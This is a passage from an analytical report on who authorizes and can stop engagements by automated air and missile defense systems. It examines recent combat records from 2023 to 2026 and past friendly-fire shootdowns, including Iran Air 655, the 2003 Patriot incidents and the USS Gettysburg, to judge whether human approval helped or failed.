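Soldiers can also block a launch with the ground safety device, a panel of switches that connects or disconnects the launch system and the interceptors. In September 2021, a small Army detachment in California provided the "human-in-the-loop" for a test launch (Sheely, 2021, *100th Missile Defense Brigade assists with MDA flight test*). Once interceptors are in the air, a "cease fire" order stops further shots at their target but, unlike "hold fire," lets those interceptors continue.

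Northern Command is responsible for the engagement. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, also headed NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of an attack, and he distinguished the two jobs in Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM's head sets record straight on missile defense boundaries with SPACECOM* (2023). Canadian officers may help provide the warning but have no say in whether to fire, according to committee testimony published by openparliament.ca. The crews used to belong to Strategic Command and came under Northern Command only for combat operations. In October 2023 they moved permanently to Northern Command, with no change to their mission, according to U.S. Northern Command (2023).

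According to the Army's manual, engineers designed the fire-control system "to operate autonomously," and the Army later developed management by exception to keep people in control. A midcourse interception usually leaves minutes for a decision, so lack of time cannot fully explain the original design. Patriot's automatic mode began as software left over from Safeguard. Short deadlines explain Phalanx's automation well, but engineers gave these other two systems more automation than their missions strictly required, and the Army had to decide later how much of it to use.

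### Who controls what

The table compares the systems in the modes that matter most for engagement authority.

| System and mode | Who enables it | Who approves each engagement | Who can stop it | What the authority covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Ship's crew | Nobody | Crew, but with only seconds to act | Threatening contacts within about 1.5 km |
| Aegis, automatic | Captain activates a prepared package | Nobody, if the track meets the doctrine | Crew, if time allows | Tracks that meet set conditions within interceptor range |
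| Patriot, semi-automatic | Battery crew | Operator, with authority from higher command | Operator, even after launch | Aircraft and missiles within range |
| Patriot, automatic | Battery crew, under higher command's rules | Nobody at the battery | Operator, even after launch | Tracks the computer classifies as valid targets, mainly ballistic missiles |
| Iron Dome | Battery crew | Operator, by most accounts | Operator, before launch | Rockets predicted to hit defended areas |
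| Integrated Battle Command System | Not clear from public accounts | A person, under the plans for Golden Dome | Not clear from public accounts | Targets within reach of any connected launcher |
| Ground-based interceptors | Two crew members, on orders from the release authority | Release authority, once per threat | Crew, by "cease fire," "hold fire" or the safety switches | Long-range ballistic missiles in space that threaten the United States |

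Automatic modes delegate very different amounts of authority. A captain who enables Phalanx gives up control over a small circle of sea and air while the gun stays on. Automatic mode on Aegis or Patriot covers a much larger area, and its safety depends on how narrowly the crew has defined the targets. A narrow doctrine statement that applies for ten minutes along one bearing may delegate less authority than a vague one that requires a hurried officer to press a button.

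Public documents seldom include the details needed to judge how much fielded systems do automatically. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) refers readers to a classified manual for the system's capabilities and planning data. The Navy does not publish its ships' doctrine statements or say how often captains activate the automatic ones. For the ground-based interceptors, the Army's manual omits the engagement criteria and does not identify who holds release authority. That authority originates with the President, but the manual also mentions firing guidance approved in advance at the Secretary of Defense level. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the decision would be left for the President to make during an attack.

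Even less public information is available on Russian and Chinese systems. Russia's AK-630 and China's Type 730 are rapid-fire naval guns that resemble Phalanx, and both countries field long-range air defenses with extensive computer control. But neither government has published the kind of manuals the United States has, which would show who may switch on automatic fire and who can stop it.

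## The combat record since 2023

Since October 2023, crews in the Red Sea, Israel, the Gulf and Ukraine have fired at thousands of missiles and drones. Their governments have said much more about how many the crews stopped than about whether a person or an automated system gave the order to fire.

### The Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in October 2023. On October 19 the American destroyer USS *Carney* shot down 15 drones and four land-attack missiles in ten hours, about one target every half hour, according to 19FortyFive's *U.S. Navy Warship USS Carney Shoots Down 15 Drones in Intense Engagement*. On February 6, 2024, the Houthis fired six anti-ship ballistic missiles over almost 15 hours, according to *Iranian-Backed Houthi Terrorists conduct Multiple Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Attacks* (2024), a press release from CENTCOM,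 the American headquarters for the Middle East. Both attacks were spread over many hours rather than concentrated in large salvos. The analyst Jan van Tol told Military Times (2024) that it remained to be seen how crews would handle more complex attacks.

The Houthis were the first to use anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat, and even a single one could leave a crew very little time. The *Carney*'s captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that his crew had to judge whether each missile was inbound and within reach, and get sailors off the deck. "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," he said (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He did not say whether that time ended when the crew launched the interceptor or at the interception. If it ended at the interception, a Mach 4 interceptor could have flown no more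 than 24 km.

Robertson also declined to discuss weapons in detail. He expressed confidence in his tactical action officers, who lead the watch in the ship's combat information center, and in the systems that detect missiles and protect the ship. His remarks are consistent with a crew that approved every shot, but also with one that had switched on an automatic Aegis doctrine statement. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes sailors who flag an inbound missile and approve firing orders, so people probably approved at least some engagements. A sailor with nine seconds to act has time to approve a shot that the computer has already prepared, but not to question it.

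The best public evidence of automatic fire comes from USS *Gravely*. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) cites four American officials who told CNN that the ship's Phalanx gun shot down a Houthi missile about a mile away on January 30, 2024. A subsonic missile covers that distance in about five seconds. SOFX reports that ships had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, which is more than 40 seconds away. Phalanx normally fires automatically at such targets, but the officials did not say which mode it was in. It is also unclear whether the ship's longer-range interceptors had missed or the crew had noticed the missile late, so nobody outside the Navy can say whether a slow decision nearly led to the loss of the ship.

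The missiles that left crews the least time to react were also the easiest to identify. One serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen at missile speed is obviously hostile, whereas drones "just act like airplanes." A former destroyer commander said that radars or sailors sometimes swap the tracks of a drone and a friendly jet on the same bearing. He also described false streaks on the radar that appear to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. He warned that crews delete such clutter so often that they could delete a real missile's track by mistake.

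By January 2025, Navy ships had fired 120 SM-2 interceptors, 80 SM-6 interceptors, 20 interceptors of two other types, and 160 shells from their five-inch guns. *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) attributes these totals to Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who also gave a rate of about two rounds per incoming missile. At that rate, the 220 interceptors would account for about 110 targets. The Navy had engaged more than 400 targets by then, so aircraft, guns and jamming must have dealt with many of the drones.

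No Houthi weapon had hit an American warship by that time, which the former destroyer commander called lucky. But Houthi weapons did hit merchant ships. In May 2024, a ballistic missile hit an oil tanker the day before the *Carney* came home.

### Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025

Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, with about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, by the Israeli military's count. It attacked again in October with about 180 ballistic missiles. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, said at a panel transcribed in AFA's *Missile Defense* (2025) that each attack was the largest volley of ballistic missiles fired up to that date. His agency had designed and tested its defenses for a dozen or perhaps a couple of dozen missiles.

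*The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a study for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank, puts the flight time of a ballistic missile from Iran to Israel at 12 to 15 minutes. Crews defending Israel therefore had minutes rather than seconds. The April attack still overloaded the Space Force operators who had to confirm the track and type of each missile after satellites detected its launch and before a warning went out. Some warnings were late and some gave the wrong type of missile, Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess told the panel. By October the Space Force had introduced "auto-release," which sends warnings without waiting for an operator. It allowed this only in a specific situation, for fear that a mislabeled track might look like an attack on North America.

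This is the clearest public case in these campaigns of a military removing a human check because people were too slow. But the check was on warnings, and a false warning does far less harm than a mistaken shot. *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy* (Davis, 2025), the service's own summary of the panel, quotes Schiess on the delays but leaves out the mislabeled tracks and auto-release.

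Israel reported that it and its partners had stopped 99 percent of Iran's April 2024 attack. In October, at least two dozen missiles got through, according to a Washington Post review of videos. Better Iranian missiles may explain part of the difference. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* finds that Iran's missiles performed poorly in April but could be quite reliable. An interception rate can make the defense look better than it was if it counts missiles that broke up on their own.

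The 12-day war of June 2025 shows how much interception rates depend on definitions. Iran fired 574 medium-range ballistic missiles at Israel, according to JINSA (2025), and the interception rate was reported at the time as about 90 percent. But according to JINSA's figures, as given by Iran International, defenders shot down 201 missiles, or 35 percent. Another 57 hit populated areas, and the remaining 316 failed, fell in open country or otherwise did not count as hits. About 90 percent of the missiles therefore missed populated areas, which is probably where the higher figure comes from. If the defenders tried to stop all 57 that hit, they intercepted about 78 percent of the missiles they engaged.

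The share of missiles that got through rose as the war went on, from 8 percent in the first week to 16 percent in the second half and 25 percent on the last day. JINSA attributes the rise to more advanced missiles with multiple warheads and decoys. Newser, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, cautions that the data do not separate out missiles that Israel deliberately let fall in open areas. If Israel was saving interceptors by the end, part of the increase came from missiles it chose not to intercept.

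Estimates of the number of THAAD interceptors used vary almost fourfold. An open-source count by Arms Control Wonk found at least 39 launches of THAAD interceptors and 34 of Israel's Arrow-3. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz identified 84 launches on video and extrapolated to 93 THAADs and 102 Arrows, according to *Report Estimates US Used $1.25 Billion Worth of THAAD Interceptors*. Unnamed sources told CNN that over 100 THAADs were used, and possibly 150, in a report that JINSA reprinted as *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors*. JINSA's own study puts THAAD's share of the interceptors at 47.7 percent, which is exactly Haaretz's ratio, so the two probably use the same count.

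The Army later said that its units had successfully engaged 125 ballistic missiles in that war, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. The 93 THAAD interceptors that Haaretz estimated the Army fired could not have stopped that many, so either the Army fired more of them or Patriot batteries stopped some of the missiles.

### The war that began in February 2026

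Iran launched more than 430 ballistic missiles on February 28, 2026, the first day of its war with the United States and Israel. Cicurel estimates that by late March it had launched about 1,560, along with 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles. It spread them over more than a dozen countries. Missiles aimed at Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates arrived in three to ten minutes.

Even so, there were probably few enough missiles for people to judge each one. Iran fired 73 medium-range missiles at Israel on the first day. If all of them had arrived together, one officer would have needed about 12 minutes to judge each for 10 seconds, so a few officers could have shared the work. The attacks then shrank quickly as American and Israeli aircraft struck the launchers. Iran had about 160 launchers left by March 11, down from 300 on March 3, according to Israeli officials, and in the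 second week it fired fewer than 30 ballistic missiles a day. The defense therefore faced an attack as large as the first day's only once, and the air strikes deserve part of the credit for its results.

Cicurel puts the interception rate above 90 percent. Park notes in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that some Gulf states reported rates of 80 to 90 percent, which the United States had not independently verified. It is unclear whether the Gulf figures include American interceptions, and the Emirates stopped publishing interception figures on March 9. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the combined defenses had intercepted more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. A rate cannot be calculated from these totals without the number of launches. The Army accounted for about 16 percent of the total, and CENTCOM refused to give TWZ the figures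 for the Navy and Air Force.

Drones scored more than 180 hits, compared with more than 90 for ballistic missiles, because Iran launched more than twice as many drones. About 5 percent of the drones and 6 percent of the ballistic missiles hit something, so the totals in Cicurel's study do not support its conclusion that drones evaded interception at higher rates. Ships in and around the Gulf had much weaker protection than land targets, and 14 of the 26 known projectiles fired at them hit.

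In Israel, the share of ballistic missiles that hit populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent between March 13 and 22. Cicurel attributes most of the rise to cluster warheads, which release 24 to 80 small bombs at high altitude. To stop them all, an interceptor must hit the missile above the atmosphere, and only Israel's Arrow-3 and the American SM-3 could do that. A faster order to fire helps only if a suitable interceptor is available. On March 21 Israeli crews fired several times at two missiles carrying large conventional warheads, but every interceptor missed. The strikes injured nearly 200 people in Dimona and Arad.

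Iran also attacked the sensors that give crews time to decide. It damaged radars and communications at seven American sites, including a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar. Cicurel thinks drones probably reached several of the radars because sensors built to watch high altitudes cannot reliably detect low-flying drones. A lost radar delays detection and can force crews to fire more interceptors at each target. In November 2026, after the main fighting had ended, Iran said it had launched six drones at an American air defense radar, according to The Irish Times (2026).

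Interceptor stocks fell faster than factories could replenish them. CSIS estimates that the United States had about 2,300 Patriot interceptors before the war, 1,030 at the ceasefire of April 8, and 759 to 827 by July 27. The drop before the ceasefire equals about two years of production of the newest type at the prewar rate of 620 a year. The United States did not fire all of these interceptors itself, because it also used some to restock its partners. Bahrain may have used 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors by late March, and Kuwait and the Emirates about 75 percent, though Cicurel stresses that these estimates are uncertain.

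Published figures for THAAD use conflict. CSIS estimates that the stock fell from 452 interceptors to between 232 and 262 by the ceasefire, so the Army used about half. CNN reported nearly 80 percent, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026) reports that three American officials told the Washington Post that the United States had fired more than 200 THAADs to defend Israel alone, along with more than 100 ship-launched interceptors. Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrows. If the officials are right, CSIS's estimate of THAAD use may be too low, because it leaves almost none for the batteries that defended the Gulf. However, the officials spoke anonymously, and some of those quoted in the article were openly critical of Israel. The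 Pentagon replied that both countries had carried the burden equitably.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has few systems that can stop a ballistic missile. It had six Patriot batteries for the whole country in 2025, according to *Iskander*, an analysis by the British defense institute RUSI. Russia's main ballistic weapons are the ground-launched Iskander and the air-launched Kinzhal. A ballistic missile covers 200 km in three to four minutes, so Ukrainian crews had less time to react than Israeli crews but far more than the *Carney*'s.

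Between September 2022 and October 24, 2025, Russia fired 939 of these missiles and Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24 percent. Ukraine intercepted none in 273 of the 345 attacks, or 79 percent, and all or most in 18. An independent 24 percent chance of intercepting each missile cannot explain this, because it would leave at most 76 percent of attacks without an interception, and fewer given that attacks averaged almost three missiles. Many of the failures were probably in places with no Patriot, where automating the decision to fire would make no difference.

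In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing Ukrainian and Western officials, reported that Russia had modified both missiles to evade Patriot by veering off course or diving steeply near the target (The Moscow Times, *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses*, 2025). The Financial Times put Ukraine's interception rate at 37 percent in August and 6 percent in September, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025) repeats those figures.

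The September figure rests on a handful of missiles. Ukraine's official tally for the month, as Euromaidan Press gives it, has one Kinzhal and two Iskanders or similar North Korean missiles shot down. Three interceptions at a rate of 6 percent imply about 50 launches. But KAS, a German political foundation that tracks the attacks, counts 108 ballistic missiles in October, an increase of 240 percent, which implies only about 32 in September and a rate of 9 percent. One more interception would have raised either figure by two or three points. RUSI also gives the 37 percent as the rate for the whole period from June to September, not for August. Its figures for 2025 cover the Iskander and its North Korean equivalent:

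| Period in 2025 | Fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| October 1 to 24 | 78 | 14 | 18% |

On this evidence, the summer was unusually good and the autumn was a return to the interception rate of early 2025. Six engagements produced 52 of the summer's 67 interceptions. The timing also suggests that new maneuvers alone do not explain the autumn decline. According to Komersant Ukrainian, an American inspector general's report for April to June 2025 already described improved Russian tactics that made Patriot harder to use. Ukraine's best months came after that. The decline was not steady either, since the rate improved again in November, according to KAS.

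RUSI considers the maneuvers plausible but unproven. A missile on a steeper path arrives faster and can therefore turn harder. But Patriot's newest interceptor has hit faster targets in tests, so sharp turns should be a bigger problem for the older type. Better decoys would fit the reports of a software change. Ukraine's Air Force offers another explanation, which is that missiles approach a city from several directions and a single system cannot detect them all.

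Saturation is the explanation most relevant to automation, but RUSI finds it unconvincing. Ballistic missiles are easy to distinguish from drones by their speed and height, and Ukraine seems to intercept a larger share of them when Russia fires more at once. That pattern may be misleading, because Russia probably fires its largest salvos at cities that have Patriots. Still, on October 29, 2025, Ukraine shot down 592 drones and 21 of 43 cruise missiles but none of the nine ballistic missiles. Too little time to decide does not easily explain this difference, since the crews that can stop ballistic missiles had only nine to assess.

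### Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, and injured more than 70 people. The military first assessed that nobody had detected the drone, probably because it flew low (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*). But the later Army investigation found that an unknown object had appeared on the radar screen at 5:31 a.m., four minutes before the explosion (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

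The watch team was following a friendly drone as it landed. Its members told investigators they had seen two objects and taken them for birds or something too far away to matter. Their radars could not classify an object as a drone. The team was tired from 12-hour night shifts, and the enlisted leader's crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions." Nobody ordered the base to take cover, although an intelligence report about 90 minutes earlier had warned of a possible attack.

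*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) cites Tower 22 as a case in which defenses failed after detection. Gopalaswamy and Dant work in the defense industry and want the government to buy better decision software for Golden Dome. The case only partly supports their argument. A clearer rule or an automatic alarm could have sent soldiers to the bunkers, and four minutes was ample time. But an automatic mode could not have fired interceptors, because the base had none. Four months earlier, its higher headquarters, Army Central, had refused its requests for a better radar and a system that could shoot down drones. The base had only jamming equipment, which the crew could have used if they had recognized the threat.

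### Were people too slow?

None of these accounts attributes a hit to an officer taking too long to approve a shot. At Tower 22 the crew failed to recognize the drone. In Dimona and Arad the interceptors missed, and much of Ukraine had no interceptors that could reach an Iskander. American and Kuwaiti crews also misidentified friendly jets and shot them down.

The militaries involved have not said how often people gave approval, so the successful intercepts do not establish that human approval worked. Patriot crews may have used automatic mode against many of the ballistic missiles, as they did in 1991, and Aegis ships may have done the same. If so, part of the success was due to automation. Governments also have reasons to publish successes and withhold other results. The known details of the four minutes at Tower 22 come from an investigation that followed three deaths, and the Army withheld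 more than half of the report. The public may never get a comparable account of a near miss that hurt nobody, such as the *Gravely*'s.

The conditions were also easier than those assumed in the hardest calculations. Most crews ashore had minutes of warning, and a ballistic missile rising from Iran or Yemen was plainly hostile. As far as is publicly known, no American ship has faced a large salvo of supersonic sea-skimmers, which would leave an officer about 10 seconds to act. The *Carney*'s experience suggests that a practiced crew can act within that time against one missile, but it is little evidence that a crew could do so against twelve.

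Because interceptors are scarce, defenders must now decide whether a target is worth an interceptor as well as whether it is hostile. Israeli officials reportedly acknowledged in March 2026 that their crews were letting some of the small cluster bombs fall to save interceptors. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that American commanders, with about 250 THAAD interceptors left, may have to take similar risks.

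## The record of mistaken engagements

Published inquiries describe in detail four mistaken engagements by American air defenses. Crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British jet and an American one in 2003, and another American jet in 2024. The first three shootdowns killed 293 people, and nobody died in the fourth. In every case, people had looked at the track before launch and could have held fire.

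### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship shot down the airliner seven minutes later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the engagement from the ship's data tapes.

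| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, civilian code | Labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 63 km | Climbing through 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code and an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 52 km | Climbing through 7,000 feet | Captain announced that he would fire at 37 km |
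| 06:52 | 37 km | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 30 km | Climbing through 11,230 feet | Began to report a descent; captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 19 km | Climbing through 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles |

The F-14 report came from attributing a transponder's reply to the wrong aircraft. A transponder is a device that answers a radio query with an identifying code. The ship's identification supervisor received a single reply in a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used. He had selected the airliner on his console, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds because an operator had to move the query zone by hand. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried it to the ship.

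The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The console of the sailor who made most of them would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he expects. The captain's air defense adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment off the consoles.

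The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, 125 of them Iranian military planes and only two of them airliners.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching a ship in combat without answering its warnings.

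Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, as Crowe said. But the frigate USS *Sides*, about 33 km away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged the plane harmless. He saw that it was at 11,000 feet and emitted no fighter radar, and he expected it to pass well clear of his ship. The comparison is imperfect because he was not in a gunfight, but it suggests that the data could support the correct judgment.

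Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed," yet he also recommended changes to the design. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly but did not show it on the large screens the captain was watching. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider displaying it there and making the query zone follow the selected track. His recommendations support the argument in *Machine Failing* (2024) that software decisions by procurement officials and contractors contributed to this accident and to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

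### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike Aegis, Patriot's computer misclassified its target. On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew queried the track, received no reply, and fired, killing both men in the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide.

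Several failures had to coincide. The Army had programmed the computer with criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and an ordinary landing approach met those criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the aircrew. The battery could not query a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio.

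The British inquiry also criticized the crew's training for teaching them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." It found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The findings are compatible, since the British faulted the rules themselves for failing to protect friendly aircraft.

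Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how the error spread. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which labeled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles.

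The published summary does not explain why both batteries misidentified the jet. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it says that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but gives no details.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It found that the batteries' operation was "largely automatic," which would have suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With that many friendly flights, even a very reliable computer makes a damaging number of errors. If it mislabeled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, crews would see about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

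The board also found that the encrypted transponder system "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises, and that air defense units shared too little information. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley wrote in his study of Patriot, quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system."

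### The *Gettysburg*

On December 22, 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two F/A-18F jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. It shot down the first and narrowly missed the second. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's pilot saw the interceptor rise and assumed it was meant for a drone or missile, until it turned toward him.

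The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation describes a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's code word "bittersweet" warns of possible friendly fire, but commanders recognized the danger too late for the call to help.

In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means subordinates speaking up firmly when a commander seems to be making a mistake. Something similar was missing on the *Vincennes*. An officer there jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial airliner), and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the crew continued to treat the aircraft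 as an F-14.

The investigators judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain more harshly than Fogarty had judged the captain of the *Vincennes*. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Task & Purpose, but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The judgments differed partly because Fogarty asked whether the decision was prudent given the information the captain had relied on, including the false reports, while the *Gettysburg* investigators considered all the information available to the captain, according to a news report carried by Ubirata Online. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover.

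### Friendly fire in the 2026 war

Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E jets on the morning of March 2, 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service still listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses in September.

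None of this establishes how the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets or whether automation played any part, but New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* presented the shootdown as a warning about AI. First accounts of such incidents can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe initially said the Iranian airliner had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

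An American F-16 pilot also ejected over the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to Slayton (2026), *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*. Because the targeting error came from another aircraft, the case provides little evidence about ship or ground defenses.

### What went wrong, and what would have helped

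The table sorts the causes in the four cases with published findings.

| Cause | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Crew took an airliner for an F-14 | Computer took a jet for an anti-radiation missile | Two batteries and a command center took a jet for a missile | Crew took a jet for a cruise missile |
| Identification signals | Crew believed a stray military code | Transponder failed; battery lacked a second code | Published summary gives no explanation | Not among the Navy's main stated causes |
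| Expectation of attack | Gunfight under way, warnings of an attack | Crew watching for Iraqi missiles | Batteries reinforced each other's belief in a missile | Houthi attack under way |
| Poor coordination | Adviser did not check the reports | Weak link to headquarters | Units repeated one another's error | Little joint training, weak backup |
| Trust in the machine | No; crew overlooked correct data | Yes; training encouraged it | Probably, given Patriot training | Not among the Navy's main stated causes |

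More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to correct itself. But a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming during the wait. The captain of the *Vincennes* knew about the aircraft for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, although Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Reading the altitude on a console takes a second or two, so his team's problem was inattention more than lack of time. Still, the captain had little time left to wait when he fired. The aircraft was covering almost 12 km a minute and was 19 km away, already within the 24 km range of the missiles he feared it carried.

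A human could have vetoed the engagement in all four cases, but this did not prevent the mistake. A veto is most useful when the person holding it has information that the crew lacks. The crew of the *Vincennes* asked their task force commander for approval to fire, and he agreed on condition that they first warn the aircraft. He had no live data link to check the crew's report, so his approval added no new evidence. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly if they had had a better connection to headquarters. For the F/A-18, better connections alone might not have helped, because the units that were sharing information all had the same error.

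Whether more automation would have saved the airliner depends on the rule being automated. The hypothetical Aegis doctrine statement described earlier would have ignored the airliner, which was flying at about 4,000 meters, above the statement's 100-meter limit. But if the crew had automated the captain's announced plan to fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turned away, the ship would have fired about a minute and a half earlier than he did. In the Tornado case, more automatic fire would not have corrected the label, but narrower criteria in the software might have prevented the shootdown. The public findings on the *Gettysburg* do not establish whether an automatic system would have classified the jets better.

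Four cases are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and near misses usually leave no public record. Some near misses are known only because something else went wrong. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, but a fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it, according to the report carried by Ubirata Online. In June 1988 an American frigate ordered a British Airways flight to change course, and the turn nearly caused a collision with another airliner.

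The closest thing to an error rate comes from Patriot in 2003. Its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of those engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot mistakenly engaged about one in 20,000. Neither figure separates shots in automatic mode from shots that an operator approved, and no count of correct automatic engagements has been published.

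## Weapon tests, operator experiments and wargames

The combat and accident records do not show how often an automatic mode fires correctly, because the militaries involved have rarely said which shots were automatic. A test could measure this, since the people running it know what every track is and can record who ordered each shot. But most publicly described tests measure only whether the equipment can follow a target and hit it.

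### Aegis against hypersonic targets

On March 24, 2025, a C-17 transport aircraft released a medium-range ballistic missile near Kauai, Hawaii. The missile carried a new target vehicle built to imitate maneuvering hypersonic weapons. The destroyer USS *Pinckney* detected and tracked it, then engaged it with a simulated version of an upgraded SM-6 interceptor, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025). Because no interceptor flew, the title of Lockheed Martin's *Aegis Combat System Demonstrates System's Capability to Counter Hypersonic Threats* (2025) overstates the result, although the text mentions that the SM-6 was simulated.

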